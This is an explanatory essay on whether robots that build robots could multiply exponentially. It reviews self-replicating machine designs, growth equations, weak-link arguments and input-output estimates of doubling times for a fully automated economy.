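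A closure percentage is meaningful only if it specifies the measure used, such as mass or cost. If a 100 kg robot contains 1 kg of bought-in electronics that account for a third of its cost, it is 99 per cent closed by mass and 67 per cent closed by cost. Whether a robot can reproduce also depends on what its surroundings supply. A robot that snaps two ready-made halves together can "reproduce" in a warehouse full of halves. For a claim about the whole economy, the fair starting point is what nature supplies, such as ore, air, water and sunlight, and everything else counts as an import.

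### Designs on paper

Von Neumann began the theory of self-reproducing machines in the late 1940s to find out what logical organisation such a machine would need. A machine that works from a description of itself must also give its offspring that description, which seems to require a description of the description, and so on without end. He solved this problem by using the same description twice. The machine first follows it to build the offspring's body, then duplicates it without interpreting it and puts the duplicate inside. Living cells treat DNA in much the same way.

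John von Neumann first imagined a machine surrounded by a supply of ready-made parts, and later worked out the details on an endless grid of squares, each of which could be in one of 29 states. His machine has full closure in information and control. He took the supply of parts and energy as given, so the design has no seed mass (the mass of the first set of machines) and no doubling time in years. It proves that self-reproduction is logically possible, but doesn't show whether a factory could do it.

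His design could also do more than reproduction requires, since it could build any structure the grid allowed and carry out any computation. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004), a survey of decades of work on physical replicators, credits Christopher Langton with showing that a self-copying system doesn't need to be able to build everything, and Richard Laing with showing that it doesn't need general computation either. So the machines in a robot industry need to be able to make only what is on their own parts list, which is much shorter than a list of everything the economy produces.

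In 1980 a NASA summer study turned the theory into an engineering proposal for a factory on the Moon. Rockets would land a seed of about 100 tonnes. Its robots would dig up lunar soil, extract useful elements, and make and assemble parts under a canopy of solar cells. The designers wanted the factory to copy itself in about a year. They expected it to make at least 90 per cent of its own mass. Earth would send the rest, mainly precision items such as electronics, which the designers called "vitamins". If the factory made 90 per cent, each 100-tonne copy would need 10 tonnes of cargo from Earth.

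Freitas, who worked on the study, set out its design requirements in 1981. The design had to deal with reliability and repair, development had to cost many orders of magnitude less than the gross national product, and the mission could not depend on launch facilities that would be unavailable for the next two or three decades. Those decades have passed, and no one has built the factory. The one-year figure was a target for a machine that existed only in drawings, so it is weak evidence of how fast real factories could copy themselves.

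Klaus Lackner and Christopher Wendt's 1995 paper, *Exponential Growth of Large Self-Reproducing Machine Systems*, set the idea in the desert. Freitas and Merkle trace the inspiration to Freeman Dyson, who had suggested rock-eating desert replicators in 1970. The smallest workable system would be a large field of solar cells and a colony of specialised machines called auxons, from the Greek word for "grow". Bass's *Robot, Build Thyself* describes suitcase-sized auxons that run on ceramic tracks between the panels. Some scrape an inch of dirt off the desert floor, others carry it away, and electric ovens process it.

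On paper, this design has the most complete closure of them all, since the colony takes in only sunlight, dirt and air. Lackner and Wendt gave much of their attention to the chemistry of extracting common elements from soil and did not produce a full parts list. The colony also illustrates the definition above, because no auxon can copy itself. Making another digger, for example, requires transporters, ovens and solar panels.

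### What people have built

Nobody has built a set of machines that copies itself from raw materials without human help. Existing machines carry out part of this process, and each depends on a plentiful supply of some input.

The best-known machine that makes some of its own parts is RepRap, a desktop 3D printer that Adrian Bowyer began developing at the University of Bath in 2005. In 2008, the first model printed the plastic parts for a second one. It could make roughly half of its own components, not counting nuts, bolts and other fasteners. People had to buy the motors, electronics and metal rods and assemble the printer. RepRaps spread as fast as hobbyists wanted to build them, so their numbers are evidence of the printer's appeal, not of how quickly it could double its numbers on its own.

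In 2005, researchers at Cornell University demonstrated a robot made of four identical cubes that could assemble another four-cube robot in about two and a half minutes. People had manufactured the cubes, including their motors and microprocessors, and placed them within the robot's reach, so this figure is the time for assembly alone, not the doubling time of a robot that makes its own parts.

The company Zyvex planned something similar on a microscopic scale. In its "exponential assembly" scheme, a robotic arm would assemble more arms, which would then assemble others. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* reports that Zyvex won a five-year, $25 million US government contract in 2001 to develop tiny assemblers, and received a patent on self-replicating manufacturing stations in 2003. Freitas and Merkle class the scheme as non-autonomous replication, since the arms would need outside help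 to multiply.

A more recent proposal, *It's time for a self-reproducing machine*, describes an "Autofac", an ordinary machine shop scaled down to a fifth of its dimensions, with a robot in place of the machinist. It would weigh 50 kg and fill one cubic metre, compared with 6,250 kg and 125 cubic metres for the full-size shop. The proposal relies on AI to run the shop. An experienced commenter objected that machining still needs people for fiddly jobs such as replacing worn cutting inserts and pulling out tangles of metal shavings. If a robot arm could do those jobs, the commenter expected exponential growth to follow. That may be right, but the shop still couldn't make its own computer chips.

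### When each copy needs a 1 per cent import

Full closure may be unnecessary for a long stretch of exponential growth. Suppose that robots weigh 100 kg each and that their factories can make everything except 1 kg of chips. The number of robots added per year is then the smaller of two quantities:

gN or I/m.

Here N is the number of robots, g is what their growth rate would be with unlimited imports, I is the yearly supply of imports, and m is the amount of imports each new robot needs. To keep the example simple, the factories and other machines grow in proportion to the robots and need no imports of their own.

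Suppose the stock starts at one million robots and doubles every year, so that g is 0.69, and the outside world supplies 100,000 tonnes of chips a year, enough for 100 million robots. In the first year the factories add a million robots, which takes only 1 per cent of the chip supply, so the cap has no effect. It starts to bind when production, gN, reaches 100 million robots a year, at a stock of about 144 million, a little over seven years after the start. From then on the factories add 100 million robots a year. The stock reaches about 430 million after ten years and 1.4 billion after twenty, compared with a billion and a trillion if doubling had continued.

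Better closure delays the cap but doesn't remove it. If engineers cut the import from 1 kg to 100 g per robot, the same supply lasts for ten times as many robots. At one doubling a year, the robots reach that higher cap only 3.3 years later.

Growth in the supply of imports helps more, though in the long run a robot population can't grow faster than its slowest-growing essential import. If chip production keeps pace with the robots, the cap never limits their growth. If chip production grows at only 10 per cent a year, the robots reach the cap about 14 months later than in the example, and their growth rate then falls towards 10 per cent.

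The cap also makes no difference if something else stops growth first. If there were only enough electricity for 50 million robots, the chips would never run short. Paying for imported chips lowers g, because the factories have to sell part of their output instead of turning it into new robots. As long as the price of chips stays the same, growth is slower but still exponential.

### Three hard cases

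Counterpoint says that Tesla and Figure AI, another maker of humanoids, both plan production lines on which robots will help human staff. Musk guessed that robots could do 10 to 20 per cent of the human work at Tesla. This is not reproduction under the definition, because the robots could not produce a second factory without the staff. Human labour, like the chips in the example, is an import whose supply barely grows. A small industry can still hire freely, so its output might double every year for some time, and robot numbers would grow just as the hypothesis predicts. The test is whether the factory could carry on by hiring people if all the existing robots stopped working. If it could, the robots are a product and not yet a cause of their own growth.

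An automated factory that buys its chips is harder to classify. It reproduces using chips supplied from outside, much as the Cornell robot reproduced using cubes supplied to it, although the factory makes a far larger share of its own parts. The classification depends largely on where the boundary of the reproducing system is drawn. If the chip plants and their suppliers are automated too, the system includes them, and the purchase is an internal transfer. If those plants need people, the system is only partly closed, and the number of robots can grow exponentially until the chip supply limits it. How soon that would happen is disputed and depends on how fast chip production could expand.

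A final case is a fully closed system that copies itself once a century. It needs no people or imports, so it reproduces in the strictest sense, provided it can repair its machines for that long. Its growth is exponential, but only about 0.7 per cent a year. An ordinary economy that doubled every 15 years would grow a hundredfold while this system doubled once, so the machines would become less important with every generation. The sixteen or so doublings between today's humanoids and one for every person would take about 1,600 years. Such a system satisfies the first two parts of the robot-growth hypothesis but fails the third, because so gradual a change would not be a break in history.

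## The conditions for exponential growth in robot numbers

Robots that can copy themselves may still multiply slowly, or stop after a few doublings. Their growth rate depends on how much each robot produces, how much it takes to build a new one, what share of that output goes into building more, and how soon the old ones wear out.

### A growth equation for robots

Let p be the value of what one robot produces in a year, and c the cost of one more robot together with its share of the plant it works in. Owners reinvest a share s of the output in robots and plant, and scrap a fraction d of the stock every year. A stock of N robots produces pN, so spN pays for spN/c new robots, while dN old ones drop out. Dividing the net gain by N gives the growth rate:

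g = s·p/c − d.

The ratio p/c is the number of robots, each with its plant, that an owner could buy in a year by reinvesting everything one robot earns. Trammell and Korinek write the same equation for capital in general. They call the ratio A and describe it as the number of machines a machine can build per year.

Suppose a robot produces output worth its own cost each year, so that p = c. If owners reinvest half the output and scrap a tenth of the robots each year, the growth rate g is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 per year, and the doubling time is 0.693 / 0.4, or 1.7 years. The other rows of the table change one assumption at a time.

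| Assumptions | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case: s = 0.5, p = c, d = 0.1 | 0.40 | 1.7 years |
| Owners reinvest everything (s = 1) | 0.90 | 9 months |
| A robot and its plant cost twice as much (p = c/2) | 0.15 | 4.6 years |
| Robots last five years instead of ten (d = 0.2) | 0.30 | 2.3 years |
| Owners reinvest a fifth (s = 0.2) | 0.10 | 6.9 years |
| Owners reinvest a tenth (s = 0.1) | 0 | never |

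The cost of the plant has a large effect on the doubling time. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock, in place of a worker who costs $30 an hour, could pay for itself in six weeks. With those figures for p and c, p/c would be about 8.8 and the doubling time about two months. But a robot arm produces nothing without a lathe to load or a furnace to tend, and Binder finds that robots and chips would be only a small fraction of an automated economy's output. The wage is also a poor guide to p in the long run, because it reflects the scarcity of workers, which the robots would end.

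### Why a fixed input stops the growth

The equation gives exponential growth only if p/c stays constant as the stock of robots rises. This can happen if the economy can produce more of every necessary input. Twice as many robots can then have twice as much steel, electricity and floor space, so each works under the same conditions as before. If the supply of one input is fixed, each robot gets less of it as the stock rises, and p falls.

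In ordinary growth models, that input is human labour, which receives about two thirds of national income. Economists commonly assume that output is proportional to K^(1/3) × L^(2/3), where K is the stock of machines and L is the number of workers. If the stock doubles and the workforce stays the same, output rises by only 26 per cent, so output per machine falls by 37 per cent. With the same starting figures, the growth rate drops from 0.4 to about 0.21 after one doubling. It reaches zero when there are about 11 times as many machines as at the start, and half of all output then goes into replacing worn-out machines.

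Trammell and Korinek cite evidence that replacing workers with machines is at least as hard today as this formula assumes. Rich economies have kept growing because new technology has raised labour productivity by about 2 per cent a year. If robots still needed human workers, growth in the number of robots would also be limited by growth in labour productivity.

### What happens when machines replace labour

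Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001) removed the limit by counting both people and machines intelligent enough to replace them as labour. While computers are expensive, nobody builds such machines, and ordinary computers make workers more productive. Once computers are cheap enough, investors can add machine workers as fast as they can pay for them.

In Hanson's model, with figures he considered conservative, world output grows by 4.3 per cent a year before machines replace workers and by 45 per cent afterwards. The doubling time falls from 16 years to 18 months, or only to 27 months if people keep some jobs because customers want a human to do them. Hanson assumed that capital never wears out and that investors can produce it instantly, both of which make growth faster.

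The 18-month figure gives less support to the robot-growth hypothesis than it appears to. Hanson assumed diminishing returns to all inputs together in order to rule out growth faster than exponential. With his figures, doubling every input raises output by only about 70 per cent, so copying alone cannot sustain growth in his model. Most of the speed comes from the falling price of computers, which he assumed would halve every two years. If that price stayed constant, his formula would give growth of only about 4.3 per cent a year, even if machines replaced all human labour. The 18-month figure would apply to robots only if the price of whole robots, including their motors, halved every two years.

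Trammell and Korinek drop the diminishing returns. In their simplest case, output is AK + BL, where each machine produces A and each worker produces B. A machine's output no longer depends on the number of workers, so output grows exponentially if A is constant and faster than exponentially if A rises, as in the fully automated economy of Aghion and colleagues. Trammell and Korinek do not estimate the probability of full automation.

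They also show that if machines can make machines without people, the stock can grow exponentially even if consumer services still need staff. In one version, consumption depends on capital and labour in the same proportions as in the formula above, so if the robot stock grew at 0.4 a year, consumption would grow at about 0.13 a year. Binder likewise says of his own estimate that whether AI can replace doctors, lawyers or babysitters is irrelevant to how fast the machine economy can grow.

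### The argument in four premises

Put together, the case for exponential growth runs as follows:

1. Machines can do every task that is necessary for making more machines.
2. No other necessary input is fixed.
3. Owners reinvest enough of the output in more machines.
4. Owners and governments permit it.

As long as all four premises hold and technology stays the same, the number of robots grows at a constant percentage rate. Human labour is a fixed input too, but it is treated in a separate premise because most of the disagreement is about it.

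### Weak links

A task is a weak link if a shortage of it holds back everything else. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes the economist Charles Jones's example of the space shuttle Challenger, which was lost in 1986 because of a faulty seal even though its other parts worked.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, build a model of the economy on this idea. Production requires many tasks, and either people or machines can do each one. Extra output from one task is a poor substitute for output from another. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how poor. When σ is below 1, every task is essential. With two tasks and σ = 0.5, for example, total output is

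Y = 1 / (1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂).

If each task yields 100 units, Y is 50. If machines make the first task infinitely productive, Y rises only to 100, because the second task limits it.

In the March 2026 version of the paper, σ is 0.3. At that value, making cognitive work that accounts for a third of the US economy infinitely productive would raise output by less than a fifth. The history of computers is consistent with this result. Computing power has grown enormously since 2000, yet the share of US business income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3 to 3.0 per cent.

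Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did a third of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81 per cent in 2023. Machines took on an average of 1.7 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year. At that rate, the human share would take about 80 years to fall from 19 to 5 per cent.

They simulate two futures. In one, automation continues along its historical path, gradually speeding up because it helps researchers find new ideas. In the other, machines improve throughout the economy as fast as they have in the computer industry. The most recent figures are from the May 2026 slides *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026). In the historical case, income per person around 2060 is only 15 per cent above its old trend. In the fast case, economic growth reaches 13 per cent a year by 2040, a rate at which the economy doubles in a little over five years. In the March version of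 the fast case, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

These figures are unsettled. Jones and Tonetti put the gain by 2060 in the historical case at 19 per cent in the January version of their paper and 13 per cent in the March version. A bigger weakness is that they asked ChatGPT to estimate which tasks machines had taken over and when. They find that in private business, machines' productivity at their tasks has risen at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's at theirs, but this minimum drops to 0.1 points when they halve the automation rate that ChatGPT estimated.

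The model conflicts with the robot-growth hypothesis less than its slow forecasts suggest. If machines eventually do every task, output becomes proportional to capital, as in Trammell and Korinek's equation, and growth explodes because the machines also keep improving. In the essay version of his talk, Jones writes that faster growth requires people to automate "the vast majority of the weak links". The dispute is therefore about which tasks machines must be able to do, and when they will be able to do them.

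Jones and Tonetti list work that people will probably do for decades, such as running a kindergarten class, playing professional sport, helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, negotiating a delicate business deal and rewiring a renovated building. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a reply on a personal blog, argues that growth may not need the tasks left to people. This argument is strong for most of the list, since building robots doesn't require kindergartens, for example. But a robot factory needs wiring, and if only people could do electrical work, that task alone would be enough to hold back the whole production chain.

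Bayesian Investor also expects robots to do general labour as well as a typical person by about 2030, and the economy to grow by at least 30 per cent a year by 2040. These forecasts rest partly on AI's rapid progress on cognitive benchmarks, which the author believes will extend to physical work. That belief is the weak point, because benchmarks of computer tasks don't measure whether a robot can deal with the slippery parts and worn tools that physical work involves.

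### If people must still do one task in twenty

Binder argues that a few tasks machines can't do would matter less than people think, because workers freed from all the other tasks could do them. If people must still do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers. He expects that engineers will probably have worked out how to automate the remaining tasks by then.

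Out of 100 workers, five do the tasks that machines can't. When machines take over everything else, the other 95 can move to those tasks, which then have twenty times as much labour. Twentyfold growth takes 4.3 doublings, or about seven and a half years at the 1.7-year doubling time.

Jones and Tonetti consider almost the same case and get a much smaller number. If machines became infinitely productive at 95 per cent of tasks and could never do the remaining 5 per cent, their formula implies that output would rise to only about 3.6 times its original level. The number is smaller because the formula does not move workers into the human tasks, so the output of those tasks stays the same. If twenty times as many people did them, total output would be twenty times higher again, or about 72 times its original level. Binder's figure is lower than 72 because he assumes that nothing can make up for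 a shortage of human work. On that assumption, output could not grow at all if nobody changed jobs.

Binder's reply therefore depends on people moving and being able to do their new work. It also depends on "one task in twenty" meaning 5 per cent of working hours. If the remaining tasks took up 20 per cent instead, the limit would be fivefold.

The reply holds even if many of the freed workers can't move to the missing tasks. If only half could, output could still grow about tenfold, one doubling less than if all of them could. If only a tenth could, the limit would be about threefold. The reply is weakest if the missing tasks need rare skills, such as repairing the machines that make computer chips, because even a large number of former drivers and cashiers would be little help. Retraining would also have to keep up with the growth in robot numbers, so most of the workforce would have to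 change occupation within about eight years.

Jones and Tonetti's full simulations do let workers move between tasks. Growth in them is slow because machines take over human tasks gradually, whereas Binder starts from AI that can already do nearly all of them. Both results could be correct, since growth could stay slow as long as automation advances at its historical pace but become fast if automation suddenly covers almost every task.

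### Other fixed inputs

Land, minerals and energy could limit growth after human labour no longer does. How much a fixed input limits growth depends on its share of income and on how easily producers can use less of it per unit of output. If they can't use less, growth stops once the whole supply is in use.

Trammell and Korinek think such a hard limit is unlikely in the foreseeable future, because natural resources receive less than 5 per cent of income and that share is not clearly rising. They prefer to assume that the fixed input, which they call land, slows growth gradually and keeps a constant 5 per cent share of income. In the example with p = c, each doubling of the robot stock would then lower output per robot by about 3.4 per cent. After ten doublings, the growth rate would have fallen from 0.40 to 0.25 and the doubling time would have risen to 2.7 years. Growth would end only after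 about 46 doublings, compared with fewer than four when labour is the fixed input.

If technology and any necessary input are fixed, growth in robot numbers is never strictly exponential, but growth that slows this gradually would be hard to tell from exponential growth for a long time. If technology improves, the fixed input need not stop growth. In Trammell and Korinek's version with a 5 per cent land share, output eventually grows 20 times as fast as technology, so technological progress of 1 per cent a year would produce output growth of 20 per cent a year.

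The calculation depends on the 5 per cent share, which applies to an economy in which resources are cheap relative to labour. If industry were far larger, some resources might be much harder to replace, and their share would then rise.

### Who would want so much?

Growth stops if owners no longer want more machines. An objection to sustained exponential growth is that production ultimately serves consumers, and nobody needs a new car every other day. If people have all they want, there is no reason to build another factory.

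Investors do normally expect to sell something, but a large part of the output of a growing machine economy would be machines, which other producers buy. Consumers are also a long way from having enough. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, not counting new goods that cheap production would make possible.

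Tenfold growth in total output is only a little over three doublings, but the number of robots could double many more times than that because robots do so little of today's work. A world that produced ten times as much could easily employ one humanoid for every person, which is more than sixteen doublings away. Demand might well limit the number of robots eventually, but they could overtake the human workforce long before then.

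A related worry is that workers who had lost their jobs could not afford the products. Trammell and Korinek find that the share of income going to labour falls towards zero when machines can replace workers everywhere. The owners of the machines receive that income instead. What the economy makes would depend on whether those owners spent the money on themselves, invested it or shared it.

How much people would invest is hard to predict. Binder says that the United States consumes about four fifths of its output and that most investment replaces worn-out capital. In the simple model, reinvesting a fifth of output would give a doubling time of nearly seven years. Binder argues that the present investment rate is low because new factories would have no workers to staff them, a problem that robots would solve. He estimates that reinvesting half would double both output and consumption every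 20 months. Trammell and Korinek are more cautious about savings, because higher returns could lead people to save more or less. People who live off capital tend to save more than people who live off wages, but much of the capital could belong to retirees who prefer to spend it.

Rivalry gives a reason to invest that doesn't depend on consumers. Suppose two states start with equal robot stocks, p = c and d = 0.1, and one reinvests everything while the other reinvests half. After two years the first has 2.7 times as many robots as the second. Machines that can make cars can also make weapons, so the second state would have reason to reinvest more even if its citizens already had all they wanted. Binder also applies this argument to companies, arguing that one that paid out its profits would lose ground to one that reinvested them.

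Rivalry between states is a good reason to expect high investment in a divided world, but it gives little reason to expect that investment to last forever. A rival's lead is frightening only if the rival might use it. States that trusted each other, or agreed on limits they could verify, could invest less and consume more. One state could also win the race and then have no rival to keep up with.

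### Regulation and competition

Governments could prevent this growth by restricting the robots, the factories or the AI that runs them. They have already acted quickly on AI. Binder mentions that the US government temporarily placed export controls on Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 days after its release.

He accepts that regulation would slow the build-out but thinks a complete stop would be very hard to achieve. If one US state banned the robots, investors would build in the next. If the United States gave them up and China didn't, China would soon have a vastly larger industrial base. Even if the two countries agreed to stop, they would have to keep every other country from importing or developing the technology, and the temptation would never go away. Forethought writes in its summary of an interview with Binder that competition makes "low-growth restraint unstable".

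Exponential growth strengthens this argument. Suppose a country with 2 per cent of the world's robots lets them double every year, while every other country keeps its number constant. In less than six years, that country would have more robots than the rest of the world. A ban that covers 98 per cent of the world's robots would therefore cause only a short delay if the other 2 per cent could keep multiplying.

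The weakness in the argument is that a country that wants the robots may not be able to build them. Binder says that an automated economy could exist almost anywhere, which may be true once the machines can make everything they need. Until then, a new robot industry would depend on imported chips and machine tools, and a few governments could cut off the supply. Regulation would be much more effective at this early stage than after a permissive country had acquired a complete set of factories, because other governments would then have no imports to withhold.

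Governments could also slow growth without banning anything. Permits and safety requirements that doubled the cost of a robot and its plant would lengthen the doubling time in the example from 1.7 to 4.6 years. Growth would still be exponential, but society would have nearly three times as long to adjust to each doubling. Competition would also push governments to relax these rules, although a delay shared by all the main producers would give none of them an advantage.

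### Possible and likely

Calculations with input-output tables or growth equations show what would happen if their assumptions held, but not how probable those assumptions are. Someone who reposted Moorhouse's podcast interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), on the Effective Altruism Forum thought Binder's analyses showed that an industrial explosion was possible but revealed "very little about its likelihood".

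The comment is fair when applied to the calculations. Binder's reasons for thinking the explosion likely are arguments about competition and investment, which the official statistics behind his growth rate do not strengthen. He asks readers to grant his central assumption, AI that can do the cognitive work humans do, and writes that no one knows whether it will arrive in 2030 or 2050.

A conclusion that depends on several plausible premises can also be doubtful. If, for illustration, each of the four had an 80 per cent chance of holding, given that the ones before it held, the chance of all four would be about 41 per cent. This calculation is too simple, because low investment or strict rules may only slow the growth, whereas a single essential task that only people can do may stop it.

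Trammell and Korinek argue that a period of rapid growth is likely at some point, because if machines that can do all work are possible at any cost, rising wages will eventually make them worth building, even if they never get cheaper. But this could take a long time. If such machines cost ten times as much as the labour they replaced, and wages rose by 2 per cent a year, they would not be worth building for about 115 years. An earlier start would require cheaper or more capable machines.

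## Estimates of the doubling time from production data

The examples so far have assumed a value for p/c, the yearly output of a robot divided by the cost of the robot and its plant. Official statistics on how much factories produce and how much capital they use make it possible to estimate this ratio. The resulting doubling times for a fully automated economy range from about four months to three years, assuming that machines can replace every worker in production.

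### Two rough calculations

Forethought made two estimates of the doubling time, both assuming today's physical technology and cheap, abundant AI to control the machines. The first divides manufacturers' physical capital by the value they add in a year. In 2022, US manufacturers added about $2.6 trillion of value using about $5.4 trillion of physical capital (Forethought's note has "billion" instead of "trillion", evidently a slip). If all that value took the form of new factories and machines, manufacturers would need 5.4 / 2.6, or about 2.1 years, to produce as much capital as they already had.

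The original factories would need 2.1 years to double the stock on their own. Davidson and Hadshar treat this as the doubling time, but if every new factory started work at once and helped to build the next, the stock would double in about 1.4 years (0.693 × 2.1). Complex factories often take more than a year to build, which brings the doubling time back towards two years.

They then adjust for labour. Wages make up very roughly half the cost of producing capital, but robots would probably cost less, and automated factories could run day and night. They expect the longer hours to outweigh the labour costs. They also think superhuman AI management might shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four. This would reduce their estimate from two years to a year or less, but it depends on a productivity gain that nobody has yet observed.

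The ratio also leaves out the capital of the industries that supply the factories with electricity, ore and transport, which would have to double as well. And not all the value that manufacturers add can become new capital, because some of them, such as breweries, can't make machinery.

The second calculation starts from a single robot. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. The dexterous humanoid described earlier counts as six workers, so it would do work worth $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months.

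Davidson and Hadshar give two reasons why the robots would take longer than five months to double. First, the price of a robot includes only a small part of the cost of the factory, because the manufacturer spreads that cost over perhaps ten years. If the robots doubled in one year, their price would have to cover the whole factory in that year, which is ten times the usual yearly charge. Second, new factories take one to two years to build today, and a five-month doubling would require finishing them in weeks. Both problems shrink at a doubling time of around two years, so the estimate rises to between one and two years. It falls to about a year if half the cost of a robot is human mental work that AI could do. Davidson and Hadshar give this method less weight than the first.

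The main text puts the initial doubling time "on the order of a year", but the appendix ends with "on the order of a few years". Just before that, the appendix mentions that the numbers of solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have at times doubled about every two years. The difference matters because, over a decade, a stock that doubles every year grows about a thousandfold, while one that doubles every three years grows about tenfold.

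### Von Neumann's growth model

A better estimate has to include every industry that a growing economy needs, in the right proportions. John von Neumann published a method for this in 1937. His model describes an economy as a list of processes, each of which turns goods at the start of a year into goods at the end. A machine that survives the year counts as both an input and an output. Nothing comes from outside, so no fixed supply of workers or land limits growth. The method finds how much to use each process so that the stock of every good grows by the same factor, and that factor is as large as possible.

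Suppose there are only two goods, steel and machines. In one year a machine can either make 20 tonnes of steel or turn 10 tonnes of steel into two new machines. Machines never wear out, and steel made in one year is available from the next. Let u be the share of machines that make machines. The stock of machines then grows each year by the factor

1 + 2u.

The remaining share, 1 − u, makes steel. Dividing the steel they make by the steel that the machine-makers use up gives the factor by which the supply of steel grows:

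20(1 − u) / 10u = 2(1 − u) / u.

A higher u speeds up the growth of machines and slows down the growth of steel. The economy can't keep growing faster than the slower of the two, so the best choice of u makes them equal:

1 + 2u = 2(1 − u) / u, which gives 2u² + 3u − 2 = 0, and so u = 1/2.

Both factors are then 2, and the economy doubles every year. For example, an economy might start with 100 machines and 500 tonnes of steel. Fifty machines make 1,000 tonnes of steel, and the other fifty use the 500 tonnes to make 100 new machines. The year ends with 200 machines and 1,000 tonnes of steel. If 60 per cent of the machines made new machines instead, the stock of machines could grow by a factor of 2.2 in a year, but the supply of steel would grow by a factor of only 1.33, and the machine-makers would soon run short of steel.

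The model also determines prices. Suppose a machine is worth 1 and a tonne of steel is worth 0.05. A steelmaker starts the year with a machine, worth 1, and ends it with a machine and 20 tonnes of steel, worth 2 in total. A machine-maker starts with a machine and 10 tonnes of steel, worth 1.5, and ends with three machines, worth 3. Both double the value of what they own. The interest rate in such an economy equals its growth rate, here 100 per cent a year, and this affects which machines are worth building.

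### From two goods to 398 industries

*The AI Industrial Explosion* applies the model to the United States, using the official input-output table for 2017, a record of what each industry buys from every other. Binder arranges the data in three matrices, or square grids of numbers, in which each column describes one industry:

- A, inputs: how many dollars' worth of each good the industry uses up per dollar of output, such as the ore and coal that go into steel.
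- B, capital: how many dollars' worth of each good it must own, as equipment or buildings, per dollar of yearly output.
- D, depreciation: how many dollars' worth of each good it must buy every year to replace what wears out, again per dollar of output.

Let x be the list of what every industry produces in a year. If nobody consumes anything, all output goes to inputs, replacements and new capital:

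x = Ax + Dx + gBx.

The last term represents the capital added for growth, because an economy growing at rate g must add g times its capital stock every year. With a single industry, the equation reduces to g = (1 − A − D) / B. If each dollar of output uses up 50 cents of inputs and 10 cents of replacements, 40 cents remain for growth. If producing a dollar of output a year takes 80 cents of capital, g is 0.40 / 0.80, or 0.5 a year, and the economy doubles every 1.4 years.

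With hundreds of industries, g and the mix of outputs x depend on each other, as the growth factor and u did in the steel example. Mathematicians call g an eigenvalue and x its eigenvector. The Perron–Frobenius theorem guarantees that there is one mix in which every industry has a positive output and all grow at the same rate. This rate, which economists call the von Neumann growth rate, is the fastest the economy can sustain. Since every industry grows at this rate, so does the number of robots.

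The three matrices leave out workers, so the calculation so far treats labour as free. To include its cost, Binder adds a robot industry and a computing industry. For each dollar it now spends on wages, an industry must rent computing power and, for physical work, also own robots. Binder assumes that a $30,000 robot replaces about four workers, because it works more than four times as many hours as a person. He assumes that a $425,000 share of a data centre, built around one server with eight AI chips, replaces about 130 workers. These robots are not mass-produced, so there are no production data to use, and Binder models their manufacture as a blend of 40 per cent machinery, 30 per cent electronics, 20 per cent motor vehicles and 10 per cent electrical equipment.

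### The results for the United States

If plants run as they do now and labour is free, the growth rate is 0.61 a year, which gives a doubling time of 1.1 years. Including the cost of robots and computing lowers the rate to 0.56 and lengthens the doubling time to 1.2 years. The effect is small because most of the capital is in other industries. In the mix of industries that grows fastest, robot factories and data centres together produce only about 2 per cent of output. Construction produces nearly 20 per cent, and machinery, which produces about 1 per cent today, produces 17 per cent.

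Plants could run for longer. The Census Bureau asks American manufacturers how much they could produce in a national emergency, with no restrictions on working hours but with normal stops for maintenance. At that level of production, the rate with robots and computing included is 0.79. If every plant ran all 168 hours of the week, the rate would be 1.26.

*The AI Industrial Explosion* then doubles the capital needed for mining and fuel, to allow for poorer deposits and a costlier energy supply, and adds average delays of one month for equipment and six months for buildings. The growth rate falls to 0.59 per year at emergency use and 0.95 per year with plants running all week. The table gives the annual growth rate at each step, with the doubling time in years in brackets.

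| Costs included so far | Current use | Emergency use | All week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 (1.1) | 0.85 (0.8) | 1.38 (0.5) |
| Robots and computing | 0.56 (1.2) | 0.79 (0.9) | 1.26 (0.6) |
| Costlier mining and fuel | 0.51 (1.4) | 0.70 (1.0) | 1.20 (0.6) |
| Delays | 0.45 (1.5) | 0.59 (1.2) | 0.95 (0.7) |
| Household consumption | 0.23 (3.0) | 0.32 (2.2) | 0.57 (1.2) |

Binder expects an automated economy to fall between the last two columns. The all-week column is better treated as a ceiling, since he acknowledges that equipment has to cool and cutting tools wear out. Running machines all week would also require the largest change from current practice in construction, the biggest industry in the fastest-growing mix. Building crews now work about 40 hours a week, so their cranes and excavators would have to run for more than four times as many hours. If machines also wore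 out in proportion to use, the rate with free labour would fall by about 0.09 in the all-week case, but by only 0.025 at emergency use.

The bottom row of the table allows for consumption. It comes from the Ramsey model, a standard description of how a patient planner would divide output between consumption and investment. The planner chooses the growth rate

(g − ρ) / η,

where g is the von Neumann rate, ρ measures impatience, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Setting ρ to 0.1 and η to 1.5 reproduces Binder's results almost exactly. The growth rate falls from 0.59 to 0.32 at emergency use and from 0.95 to 0.57 with plants running all week, so the doubling times rise to 2.2 and 1.2 years.

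The choice of η affects the estimated doubling time about as much as anything in the production data. Published estimates of η range from about 1 to 2. With ρ still at 0.1, the doubling time at emergency use would be 1.4 years at the low end of that range and 2.8 years at the high end.

### Other countries

To check whether American industry is unusually good at reproducing itself, Binder repeated the free-labour calculation at current use for 18 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, with only 45 industries for each. He excluded Ireland, where multinational companies book profits they earn elsewhere, and the United Kingdom, where the capital data look faulty. Rates in the other 16 countries range from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France, with an average of 0.54. Excluding Ireland and the United Kingdom made the result more cautious, because they had the highest rates and would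 have raised the average to about 0.60.

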